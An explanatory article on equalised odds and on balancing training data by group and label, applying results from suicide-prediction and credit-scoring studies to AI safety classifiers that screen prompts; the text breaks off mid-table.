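# Balancing data by group and label to equalise error rates in AI safety classifiers

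## Equalised odds, rare classes and safety classifiers

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories such as "harmful" and "benign". A classifier meets the criterion when it catches true cases at the same rate in every group and raises false alarms at the same rate in every group. The groups are usually demographic, such as race or sex, but the definition works for any division of the data. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and tried it on American credit scores.

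Ordinary training rarely produces equal error rates across groups when true cases are more common in one group than in another. One remedy is group-and-label balancing, which resamples or weights the training examples so that every combination of group and label counts equally. It has brought classifiers close to equalised odds in predictions from medical records and other tabular data. Developers of large AI models now use classifiers to detect rare harmful content in prompts and answers, but it is much less clear whether balancing works for these.

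### Error rates in a small example

Suppose a classifier screens 100 messages in dialect A and 100 in dialect B, and we know the true label of every message.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 16 | 6 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 4 | 4 |
| Benign, flagged | 8 | 18 |
| Benign, not flagged | 72 | 72 |
| All messages | 100 | 100 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all messages that are harmful: 20% in dialect A and 10% in dialect B. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. It is 16 out of 20 in dialect A (80%) and 6 out of 10 in dialect B (60%). The false positive rate is the share of benign messages that the classifier flags. It is 8 out of 80 in dialect A (10%) and 18 out of 90 in dialect B (20%). Medical papers often instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

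Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful. It is 16 out of 24, or two thirds, in dialect A and 6 out of 24, or a quarter, in dialect B. Precision therefore depends on how common harm is as well as on how well the classifier works.

All the messages that share one group and one label form a cell. The example has four cells: 20 harmful and 80 benign messages in dialect A, and 10 harmful and 90 benign messages in dialect B. Each true positive rate or false positive rate is calculated from a single cell.

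### Equalised odds and its neighbours

Write y = 1 for a harmful item and y = 0 for a benign one. Equalised odds requires that

P(flag | group a, label y) be the same for every group a, for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The formula requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. If it holds, knowing an item's group as well as its true label doesn't help predict whether the classifier will flag it. The classifier in the example violates both conditions, because it flags benign messages in dialect B twice as often as those in dialect A and misses harmful ones twice as often.

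Equal opportunity, also from Hardt and colleagues, is a weaker requirement that covers only y = 1. If the classifier caught 8 of the 10 harmful messages in dialect B but still flagged 18 of the 90 benign ones, it would satisfy equal opportunity but violate equalised odds.

The term "equal opportunity" can mislead when applied to safety work. In the lending example, y = 1 marks the people who would repay, so equal opportunity protects deserving applicants. In screening, y = 1 marks harmful content, so equal opportunity guarantees only that the classifier catches harm equally well across groups. It doesn't cover errors on the y = 0 class, which includes innocent users whose messages are flagged. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that calling the undesirable outcome "positive" inverts the meaning of the two errors and often causes confusion.

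Demographic parity requires equal flag rates, whatever the true labels. The classifier in the example satisfies it exactly, flagging 24 messages out of 100 in each dialect, yet it treats the two dialects very differently. A perfect classifier would violate demographic parity, because it would flag 20 messages in dialect A and 10 in dialect B. Hardt and colleagues raise both objections. Equalised odds always permits the perfect classifier, which is a large part of its appeal.

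Critics of equalised odds point out that when base rates differ between groups, the most accurate classifier will generally have unequal error rates, so enforcing equality makes the classifier worse for some group than it needs to be. *Classification* replies that the criterion draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, and that measuring error rates by group gives decision makers a reason to collect better data for the groups they serve badly. This is a more convincing argument for measuring error rates by group than for requiring them to be equal.

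A gap in error rates also doesn't show what caused it. Hardt and colleagues constructed two artificial cases. In one, the best score uses group membership itself, and in the other it uses only a directly predictive trait, such as wealth, that happens to differ between groups. Label, group and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based only on those three can distinguish profiling from legitimate prediction.

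### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers give each item a score, with higher scores for items more likely to be harmful, and flag every item whose score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove items from the flagged set, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate both fall or stay level. If the score is the true probability that an item is harmful, a threshold of 1/2 minimises the expected number of mistakes, which is the right goal when false alarms and misses are equally bad. A higher threshold is better when false alarms are worse, and a lower one when misses are worse.

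The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-offs available to a classifier by plotting its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The area is 1/2 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

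Drawing a separate curve for each group shows what kind of unfairness a classifier has. Suppose a classifier scores every message in dialect B 0.1 too high, but ranks harmful messages above benign ones just as well as in dialect A. The two curves then have the same shape, but a common threshold falls at a different point on each. Setting the threshold 0.1 higher for dialect B makes the error rates equal.

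Suppose instead that the classifier ranks messages in dialect B less well. The curve for dialect B now lies below the other group's, and separate thresholds can equalise both error rates only where the curves cross. They may cross only at the end points, where the classifier flags everything or nothing. Hardt and colleagues solve this by having the system decide at random, with a set probability, on items in the better-served group whose scores fall between two thresholds. This lowers that group's performance to match the other's. At each false positive rate, the best equalised-odds classifier this method can produce does only as well as the worst-served group allows. To do better, the developer needs a score that ranks dialect B messages better, which adjusting thresholds can't provide. Separate thresholds also require the system to know each item's group when it makes a decision.

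People easily mistake calibration for equal error rates. A score is calibrated if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the items scoring 0.3 are harmful. Calibration by group means that this holds within each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) lists three standard fairness criteria, independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence is demographic parity, separation is equalised odds, and sufficiency is calibration by group, except that the scores may need relabelling. Ordinary training tends to produce calibration by group as long as the model can detect the group from the data, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score calibrated within each group generally violates equalised odds.

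### When true cases are rare

Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier labels correctly, becomes nearly useless when one label has far more examples than the other, which is called class imbalance. Even in the small example, the classifier is right on 78 of the 100 messages in dialect B, while a program that never flags anything would be right on 90.

Real data can be far more imbalanced. In *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021), Bhat, Reeves and Goldman-Mellor tried to predict death by suicide from about 44.9 million records of emergency department visits in California. Of those records, 40,831 belonged to patients who died by suicide, fewer than one in a thousand. A model that predicts no deaths would therefore have perfect specificity and more than 99.9% accuracy, but it would miss every patient who died by suicide.

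A classifier that never flags anything also satisfies equalised odds, because its true positive and false positive rates are zero in every group. Equal error rates are not evidence that a classifier works well, so Hardt and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy equalised odds.

Rarity also makes the true positive rate hard to measure. Its denominator is the number of true cases in a group, regardless of how many benign items the group has. In dialect B, which has ten true cases, catching one more or one fewer changes the rate by ten percentage points.

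### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a prompt, an AI output or a whole exchange is harmful. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes smaller AI systems that run alongside its model Claude Fable 5 and activate when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces harmful output. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* gives a longer list of screened topics, including cybersecurity, chemistry and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

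When a classifier flags an exchange, the system may refuse the request or hand it to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does with biology. The provider can also send the exchange to a human reviewer, and can restrict or close the account. Classifiers are one safeguard among several. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* also mentions training the model itself to decline dangerous requests and searching past use for patterns of misuse.

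These consequences give the false positive rate a different weight than it has in medicine. Bhat and colleagues imagined that a flagged patient would get a phone call or a postcard, so they judged a missed death far worse than a needless offer of help. A flag from a safety classifier takes help away from the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A biologist without that access who is wrongly flagged has to use a weaker model instead of the strongest one.

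Developers sometimes accept false positives on purpose. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, knowing that the classifiers would still block some benign requests. On the ROC curve, this means accepting a higher false positive rate to reduce misses.

A prompt usually comes with no record of the writer's dialect, nationality or first language, but a classifier can still detect these traits from the text. *Classification* shows how many features, each only faintly related to a group, can together identify the group with high accuracy, and ordinary prose is full of such features. Without group records, however, auditors cannot compute the classifier's error rates by group.

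### Balancing the training data or the evaluation data

Balancing the training data changes the classifier. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) gives each training example a weight that depends on its group and label. The learning algorithm minimises the weighted total of its errors, so different weights produce a different model with different scores. *FairBalance* contrasts this weighting with methods that adjust thresholds after training, which leave the ROC curve unchanged. Instead of weighting examples, Bhat and colleagues draw equal numbers of records from every combination of group and label, a procedure they call the equity-directed bootstrap.

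New training data can change a safety classifier substantially, even when the aim isn't to balance groups. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its rules defining restricted biology content, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

Balancing the evaluation data changes what the evaluator measures, not the classifier. Suppose an evaluator randomly discards half of the benign messages in dialect B. About 9 of the remaining 45 are flagged, so the false positive rate is still 20%, and the true positive rate is still 60%. Precision rises from 25% to 40% because 6 of the 15 flagged messages are now harmful, but the classifier treats no user better than before. The two error rates stay the same because the evaluator sampled at random within a cell; choosing the hardest messages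 would have changed them too. Evaluators of safety classifiers often both rebalance the data and select hard messages to build an enriched evaluation set, which deliberately contains more harmful or difficult cases than real traffic.

Bhat and colleagues balance only the training records. They leave the test records unchanged and compute sensitivity and specificity separately for each group.

### The assumptions behind the correction

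Balancing by group and label rests on conditions that researchers can often take for granted with tables of patients or borrowers. Yu and colleagues assume that every label is correct. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern point out in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) that most fairness methods also assume the true group of every data point is on record. They prove that the adjustment by Hardt and colleagues still narrows an existing gap in error rates when random mistakes affect fewer than half of the group records used for fitting and all four group-and-label cells are equally large. Their proof assumes that the system is given the true group when it makes its decisions.

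Each combination of group and label must also have enough examples. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because, they say, group and label are "reasonably well balanced". Bhat and colleagues left Native American patients out of their analysis because they judged 275 positive records too few to support general predictions.

Balancing also assumes that the population stays the same. The standard theory in *Classification* treats the population as a fixed distribution that predictions cannot influence, but people who want dangerous help from an AI model disguise their requests to get past the classifier. Harmful requests are also rare, thresholds are strict, and group membership is often unknown. Which of the assumptions behind balancing still hold when the data are AI outputs rather than patient records?

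## How balancing training data by group and label equalises error rates

Bhat and colleagues designed the equity-directed bootstrap for hospital data, where the records include each patient's race and the labels come from linked death certificates. Statisticians already train on equal numbers of positive and negative cases when positive cases are rare. Bhat and colleagues treat unfairness between groups as another kind of imbalance, so the bootstrap balances the data by group as well.

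### The equity-directed bootstrap

A bootstrap draws at random from existing data and can draw the same row more than once. This one has five steps:

1. Split the records by group and label. Four racial or ethnic groups and two outcomes give eight cells.
2. Divide each cell into training records (60%), test records (20%) and validation records (20%).
3. Draw the same number of rows, M, from every training cell. Where a cell has fewer than M rows, draw with replacement, so that rows repeat.
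4. Pool the draws and train any classifier on them.
5. Choose one threshold for all groups, then test each group separately.

With M set to 500,000, the training set had four million rows, drawn from cells of very different sizes. Asian patients who died by suicide accounted for 1,334 records, about 800 of them available for training, so each of those 800 appeared about 625 times on average. White patients who did not die by suicide had more than 13 million training records, and the draw used fewer than 4% of them.

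For comparison, Bhat and colleagues trained the same models on data balanced only by label, with one million positive and one million negative records drawn without regard to race. Any difference between the two sets of results therefore comes from balancing the groups. The table gives the test results for logistic regression.

| | Sensitivity, label only | Sensitivity, group and label | Specificity, label only | Specificity, group and label |
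|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Black | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Hispanic | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| White | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Range | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

With label-only balancing, the model caught 91% of suicide deaths among White patients and 48% among Hispanic patients. It also flagged 69% of the White patients who did not die by suicide, compared with 17% of the Hispanic patients who did not. Balancing by group and label almost closed the gap in deaths caught and greatly narrowed the gap in false alarms. The other three models improved too. For random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, the range of sensitivity across groups fell from 0.75 to 0.07. Naive Bayes improved least, from 0.34 to 0.11.

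Bhat and colleagues obtained these results with a very lenient threshold, set so that specificity in the training data was close to 0.56. At that level, the models flagged about 44% of the patients who did not die by suicide. In 100,000 typical records, they would raise roughly 44,000 false alarms and catch about 70 of 91 true cases. A hospital might accept this if it only sends flagged patients a postcard, but a safety classifier needs a far stricter threshold, where the groups' error rates could diverge again. The results also exclude Native American patients, who had the highest suicide rate of any group, at 170 per 100,000 records.

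Another weakness of the test was that it treated each hospital visit as independent, although the 40,831 positive records came from only 9,736 patients. In a follow-up, *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths*, Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor (2022) ensured that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. They drew 7,500 rows from each cell, set specificity near 0.76 and repeated everything with ten random seeds. For logistic regression, balancing by group and label reduced the range of sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.14 and the range of specificity from 0.38 to 0.08.

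That is still a large improvement, but 0.14 is much larger than 0.02. The stricter threshold, the smaller draws and the cleaner split could each explain the difference. Some of the remaining range is also noise. Sensitivity for Black patients had a standard deviation of 0.09 across the ten runs, and four noisy estimates will differ even if the true rates are equal.

Balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients within each group. In the follow-up, the area under the ROC curve for logistic regression fell from 0.77 to 0.76 for Asian patients, from 0.73 to 0.71 for Black patients and from 0.73 to 0.72 for White patients, and stayed at 0.77 for Hispanic patients. Each group therefore moved to a new point on much the same curve as before. The model flagged fewer White patients and more patients from the other groups, and sensitivity for White patients fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Reeves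 and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group. These models did about as well, with ranges of 0.16 and 0.10. Most of the original gap seems to have come from thresholds that were wrong for each group, which balancing can correct.

### Why it works

Write Z for everything the classifier uses except group membership. Suppose that, once we fix the label, Z has the same distribution in every group:

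P(Z | group a, label y) = P(Z | label y).

When the features Z carry no information about the group beyond what the label gives, Z and the group are conditionally independent given the label. Any rule that uses only Z then has the same true positive rate in every group, and the same false positive rate. This property, called equalised odds, holds at every threshold, even if base rates differ between groups or the rule is inaccurate.

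Error rates become unequal when a model uses group membership, which ordinary training encourages. White patients accounted for about 74% of the positive records in the California data and 51% of the negative ones. After balancing by label only, about 59% of the White records in the training set are positive, compared with 31% of the Hispanic ones, so race alone is a useful predictor of the label.

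Label-only balancing multiplies the odds of a positive label in every group by the same factor, so it preserves the ratio between groups' odds. The coefficients of the logistic regression reflect this. Logistic regression predicts the log-odds of a positive label, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a negative label, by adding an intercept and a contribution from each feature. In the model with label-only balancing, being White contributed 1.14 more than being Hispanic, almost the same as the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' actual odds of suicide death, which is 1.18.

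When every cell has M rows, exactly half of each group's records are positive, and group membership alone no longer predicts the label. If conditional independence holds, group membership adds nothing to the other features either. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a label given group and features is proportional to

P(Z | label) × P(group | label) × P(label).

In the balanced data with four groups, P(group | label) is 1/4 and P(label) is 1/2, so an example's group alone does not help predict its label. When Bhat and colleagues trained a logistic regression on balanced data, the coefficients for the four groups lay between −0.31 and −0.22, compared with a range of −1.06 to 0.12 when they balanced by label only.

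### When the features differ between groups

Conditional independence is a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold exactly for hospital records. Reeves and colleagues note that a mental health diagnosis predicts suicide but that Black, Hispanic and Asian people are less likely to receive one. Among patients who later die by suicide, the most informative feature may therefore be more common in one group than in another.

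Suppose, in an invented example, that 60% of the true cases in group A have a diagnosis on record but only 30% of those in group B do, and that 10% of the other patients in each group have one. In data balanced by group and label, a patient with a diagnosis has an 86% chance of being a true case in group A and a 75% chance in group B. Without a diagnosis, the chances are 31% and 44%. With a threshold of 1/2, the model flags exactly the patients who have a diagnosis. Its false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but its true positive rate is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. Balancing can't remove this gap because it changes how many patients each combination of group and label contributes, not the share of them who have a diagnosis.

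After balancing, a feature that only reveals the group doesn't help predict the label, so a model can ignore it. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was above or below five, and each picture had a strip of red or blue noise that stood for the group. When colour and label were strongly correlated in training, the model relied on the colour, and its equalised-odds gap was 0.54 on test data without the correlation. Balancing colour and label jointly reduced the gap to 0.02, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the model's internal representation of the picture.

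Balancing failed in two variants of the experiment. Schrouff and colleagues first added a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label, but balanced only on the original factor. The model reached 65% accuracy overall and 56% in its worst group, with an equalised-odds gap of 0.09. In the second variant, they made the colour of the noise depend on group and label together, so that one colour appeared only when both were zero. That colour always identified the label, so it remained useful for predicting the label after balancing. The equalised-odds gap was 0.55, and accuracy in the worst group was zero.

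These failures are hard to predict from group and label counts, because the counts were perfectly balanced in every case. A developer also needs some idea of how the features arise. Schrouff and colleagues represent this with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Based on their analysis, they recommend penalising unequal predictions for the entangled colours instead of balancing the data.

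Bhat and colleagues observed a milder version of this in simulations with three groups and twenty other features. They measured how far the ratio of predicted odds between groups was from one. When the other features were independent coin flips, balancing reduced the average distance from 0.83 to less than 0.005. When the features were correlated with each other, balancing reduced it only from 0.63 to 0.10. They suspect that the correlated features had also become accidentally correlated with group.

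### The shift in the intercept

For any single group, we can calculate exactly what balancing does to a predicted risk. Take a group with base rate p. Let s₁ be the number of training rows per original positive record and s₀ the number per original negative record. Rows enter the training set at random within a cell, regardless of their other features, so for any set of features

balanced odds = real odds × s₁/s₀.

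The two cells end up the same size when s₁ × p = s₀ × (1 − p), which makes the ratio s₁/s₀ equal to (1 − p)/p. In logarithms,

balanced log-odds = real log-odds + log((1 − p)/p).

Balancing therefore adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in the group, which is equivalent to changing the model's intercept for that group. The constant is larger for groups with lower base rates. It is 6.62 for White patients, who have 133 positives per 100,000 records, and 7.80 for Hispanic patients, who have 41. These shifts don't depend on conditional independence, which matters only for whether they equalise error rates.

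A balanced score of 0.5 means log-odds of zero. Subtracting the shift gives real odds of p/(1 − p), so the patient's real risk is p, the group's base rate, which is 0.133% for a White patient and 0.041% for a Hispanic patient. The model gives both patients the same score despite this difference. A hospital that can make a fixed number of phone calls would reach more of the patients who will die by suicide if it ranked everyone by real risk. Under equalised odds, it reaches fewer of these patients overall but misses the same share of them in each group.

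A balanced model's scores are therefore poorly calibrated, which is a serious problem when a provider sets strict thresholds. If the base rates are known, subtracting the shift caused by balancing recovers the real risk, but also restores the original differences between groups.

A different threshold for each group would have the same effect as the shift. Adding c to a group's intercept and keeping the threshold at τ gives the same decisions as leaving the intercept alone and using the threshold

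1 / (1 + eᶜ × (1 − τ)/τ).

With τ = 0.5 and c = 6.62, this is 0.00133, which is again the White base rate. Bhat and colleagues found in simulations that adjusting a trained model's intercepts brought the odds ratios about as close to one as balancing did. They suggest adjusting intercepts or thresholds when retraining is too expensive.

Balancing has one practical advantage over separate thresholds, which require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. A developer can balance the training data and then train a classifier that does not take group as an input. Such a classifier might still infer race from a patient's county or insurance, but after balancing, that inference does less to improve its predictions on the training data. Because the classifier has only one intercept, balancing is no longer exactly equivalent to using group-specific thresholds. The California results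 don't show how well this works, because the models in both papers took recorded race as an input.

### Weighting instead of resampling

Copying a row 625 times has the same effect as multiplying its contribution to the training loss by 625. If a cell has n rows and the bootstrap draws M rows from it, each row appears M/n times on average. Bhat and colleagues show that the expected training loss is therefore the ordinary loss with each row weighted by its cell's M/n. They derive this for logistic regression, and the argument extends to neural networks and other models that minimise a sum of losses over examples.

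The choice between weighting and resampling depends mostly on computing resources. Weighting uses every record, including tens of millions of negative ones. Resampling discards most of the records in large cells, which adds some randomness but means training takes much less computation. When Bhat and colleagues kept all the negative records in their label-only comparison and copied the positive ones to match, the training set became 26 times larger and the results barely improved.

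Several weighting methods differ only in the weight they give to each cell. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders introduced, compares a cell's size with the size it would have if group and label were unrelated. Its weight is

(group size × number of examples with the label) / (total size × cell size).

FairBalance, from Yu and colleagues, uses group size divided by cell size. Their FairBalanceVariant uses one divided by cell size, which apart from the constant M is the weight implied by the equity-directed bootstrap. Applied to the earlier example of 100 messages in each of two dialects, the formulas give:

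| Cell | Messages | Reweighing | FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, dialect A | 20 | 0.75 | 5.00 |
| Benign, dialect A | 80 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| Harmful, dialect B | 10 | 1.50 | 10.00 |
| Benign, dialect B | 90 | 0.94 | 1.11 |

Reweighing makes harmful messages 15% of the total weight in each dialect, matching their share of the whole dataset, while FairBalance makes them 50%. Both methods remove the difference between the dialects, but FairBalance also raises the predicted risk of every message. In an ideal logistic regression, this increase is the same for all messages, so a higher common threshold would cancel it.

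Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic examples instead of weighting the real ones. It interpolates between similar real examples until all the cells are the same size. On a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, Yu and colleagues measured runtimes of about ten minutes for Fair-SMOTE and less than a second for FairBalance.

### The conditions behind FairBalance

Yu and colleagues asked which weights allow ordinary training to reach equalised odds. In one group, let W₁ and W₀ be the total weights of the positive and negative examples, and let t and f be the average scores that the model gives them. Logistic regression with an intercept balances its errors, so that the total by which it scores positive examples too low equals the total by which it scores negative ones too high. If this holds within each group, then

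W₁ × (1 − t) = W₀ × f.

Yu and colleagues derive the within-group version by assuming that the groups' data distributions are independent of each other. This version also holds whenever the model has a separate coefficient for each group.

The weighted ratio of positives to negatives, W₁/W₀, equals f/(1 − t), so t and f can each be the same in every group only if this ratio is too. Ordinary training with equal weights violates this necessary condition whenever base rates differ between groups. The condition doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, because when t = 1 and f = 0, the equation W₁(1 − t) = W₀f holds for any weights.

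If W₁ = W₀ in every group, the equation simplifies to t + f = 1. The two averages then have the same sum in every group, which is the sufficient condition that Yu and colleagues prove. FairBalance meets both conditions. Reweighing meets the necessary condition, but meets the sufficient one only if the two labels are equally common overall.

Equal sums are a much weaker condition than equalised odds. One group could have averages of 0.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives, and another 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs sum to one, but the model separates positives from negatives far better in the first group. In the original dialect example, the true and false positive rates sum to 0.9 in dialect A (0.8 + 0.1) and 0.8 in dialect B (0.6 + 0.2). If the classifier got worse and flagged 30% of benign messages in dialect B instead of 20%, the sums would be equal. However, the false positive rate would be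 three times as high in dialect B as in dialect A, and the classifier would still miss twice the share of harmful messages.

The proof also concerns average scores, whereas users are affected by whether a score crosses the threshold for a flag. Two groups with the same average score can have very different shares above that threshold.

Yu and colleagues tested the methods with logistic regression on eight datasets, using 30 random splits of each. The table below gives the median test results for three of them. The task in Adult is to predict high income from census data, in COMPAS whether defendants reoffend, and in the credit data whether borrowers default. The groups combine sex and race in Adult and COMPAS, and sex and age in the credit data. The favourable outcome counts as positive, so the true positive rate in COMPAS is calculated over people who did not reoffend.

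| Data | Method | Largest gap in true positive rate | Half the largest gap in the sum of the two rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Adult | Reweighing | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Adult | Fair-SMOTE | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Adult | FairBalance | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS | Reweighing | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS | Fair-SMOTE | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
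| COMPAS | FairBalance | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Credit default | None | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Credit default | Reweighing | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Credit default | Fair-SMOTE | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Credit default | FairBalance | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

FairBalance works well on Adult and COMPAS, but on the credit data it made both gaps larger and lowered accuracy by twelve percentage points. The corresponding gaps in average scores fell there from 0.08 to 0.02 and 0.01, so the proven guarantee held even though the actual decisions became less fair. This probably happened because balancing shifted the scores while the threshold stayed at 0.5, leaving many customers' scores near the threshold, where small differences between groups affected more decisions. Reweighing left the overall base rate unchanged and avoided the problem.

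When the two measures conflict, Yu and colleagues prefer the one based on sums because it covers both error rates. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in a sum, so it is safer to report the two gaps separately. Reweighing was in the top rank on six of the eight datasets and FairBalance on four when judged only by average scores for positive examples.

Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, avoided the cancellation by averaging the absolute gaps in the two rates between men and women. Their results suggest that balancing the labels alone can be worse than doing nothing. On Adult, with a support vector machine (a classifier fitted to leave the widest margin between the two labels), the average gap was 0.19 without balancing, 0.31 when they created synthetic examples to balance the labels, and 0.04 when they balanced the labels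 within each sex. On COMPAS the figures were 0.20, 0.22 and 0.02. On a smaller German credit dataset, balancing the labels alone reduced the gap from 0.11 to 0.05, and balancing them within each sex reduced it to 0.03.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) reports less favourable results for Reweighing, which it tested on data with deliberately introduced biases. For classifiers trained offline, fairness improved modestly in most cases, but predictive performance fell in every scenario.

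### Which group bears the cost

Error rates can be equalised by serving one group better or another worse. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) applied Reweighing to 3,000 simulated datasets with base rates between 7% and 14%. Reweighing narrowed the gap in missed cases between the two groups, partly by missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate. The effect was strongest when that group was a minority. Its share of missed cases rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from this increase. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

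The intercept shift explains why reweighing leaves the minority group worse off. In these simulations, the minority made up 20% of the data and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. Reweighing gives both groups the overall base rate of 10.7%, which is much closer to the majority's. In log-odds, the minority's base rate falls by about 0.26, while the majority's rises by only 0.08.

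Ionescu and colleagues argue that Reweighing implicitly enforces demographic parity. Their simulated data favour this reading because the features had the same distribution in both groups overall, but not within each label. With such data, a rule that ignores group produces equal flag rates but only roughly equal error rates. A more general concern is that the same correction would make a safety classifier miss more harm in the group with the higher base rate, while raising fewer false alarms against its innocent members. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error is worse.

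### Resampling the group instead of the rows

Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, resample the group attribute rather than the training rows. They give each row a fake group, drawn at random using only the row's label. If 30% of the positive examples belong to group A, each positive example has a 30% chance of receiving A as its fake group. Predictions satisfy equalised odds with respect to the fake groups by construction. A second model is trained to distinguish real combinations of prediction, group and label from combinations containing the fake group, and training penalises the main model when the two are easy to tell apart.

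The penalty acts directly on the predictions, so this method doesn't rely on the features being alike across groups. But in a simulated regression problem where 90% of the data came from one group, it raised the typical error for that group from 1.79 to 3.35 while lowering the minority's from 4.96 to 3.07. The same fake groups also provide a statistical test of whether any existing classifier violates equalised odds, no matter how its developers trained it.

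### The smallest cell

All the balancing methods depend on how many examples the smallest cell contains. Suppose a developer has a million labelled messages, 5% of them from one group, and 0.05% of that group's messages are harmful. The group then has 50,000 messages, of which only 25 are harmful. To fill a cell of 50,000, the bootstrap must copy each of the 25 about 2,000 times. Weighting would give each of them 2,000 times the weight of a benign message from the same group. If the developer first sets aside 40% of the data for validation and testing, only 15 harmful messages remain for training.

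Twenty-five examples are enough to estimate the intercept shift fairly well. The standard error of the log of a count is about one over the square root of the count, which is 0.2 here, compared with a shift of 7.6. But the examples contain little information about what harmful messages from this group look like, and copying them adds none. A flexible model can memorise them, and will then appear to catch every harmful message in the training data while missing new ones. Interpolating between the 25, as Fair-SMOTE does, only produces variations on the same few messages. Drawing fewer rows from every cell would reduce the repetition but waste nearly all the benign data.

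Cells this small occur in real medical data. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* tested models on two patient populations, one with a single Black patient who had a suicide attempt and the other with twelve. In some tests, the models caught none of these patients. Reeves and colleagues suggest that balanced training may still work where a group is too small for its own model, because a shared model can also learn from other groups' cases. This helps to the extent that true cases look alike across groups, which is the conditional independence condition, and a cell of 25 is too small to check whether that condition holds.

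## Which groups a safety classifier can treat unequally

The California hospital records listed each patient's race, so Bhat and colleagues could balance the data by race, use race as a model input and compute error rates for each group. A message to an AI model doesn't come with a group label. Its "group" could be the writer's demographic group, an identity the text mentions, the language or dialect of the text, or the writer's occupation. A single message often involves several of these groups, as when a Brazilian nurse writes in English about Muslims.

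### Where group labels come from

The user's demographics are the closest match to race in the hospital records, and the hardest to obtain. Providers rarely ask for them, and much training data is synthetic, so no real user wrote it. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available prompt classifier that Astroware AI trained on about 1.2 million largely synthetic prompts based on a written set of rules. When a real message arrives, the provider usually knows the user's race only if the user mentions it. The classifier can sometimes infer race from dialect, topic or self-description, and researchers sometimes use names as a stand-in for it.

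The identity that a text mentions is much easier to label, because annotators can read it off the text and a program can create it by substitution. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, insert different groups into sentences such as "[group] should not be allowed to live here" and compare the toxicity scores that a language model gives. In their illustration, the scores are 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for White people and 0.82 for immigrants. If the scores differ too much, their system asks the model to score the sentences again and make the scores nearly equal. The new scores agree, but they may still be wrong.

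Language is also easy to label. Astroware tagged every training record with its language, and a program can identify the language of most incoming messages, though those that mix languages or use unusual spellings are harder. Dialect labels are rarer because a dialect shares most of its words with the standard language and many speakers switch between the two.

A classifier can treat occupations unequally because the ordinary work of biologists and security researchers resembles misuse. Training data seldom include the user's job, but developers can label the topic instead. Astroware added harmless prompts on topics close to each harmful category, including authorised security testing, vulnerability disclosure and laboratory safety. Users can also state their occupation, but an attacker could falsely claim to be a virologist. An application process, like the one for Claude Mythos 5.2, gives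 the provider a more reliable label.

| Group | Label in training data | Label at screening | Can the classifier infer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's demographics | Rarely | Only if the user gives it | Sometimes, from dialect, topic or self-description |
| Identity mentioned | Yes, from annotators or substitution | Yes, from the text | Usually |
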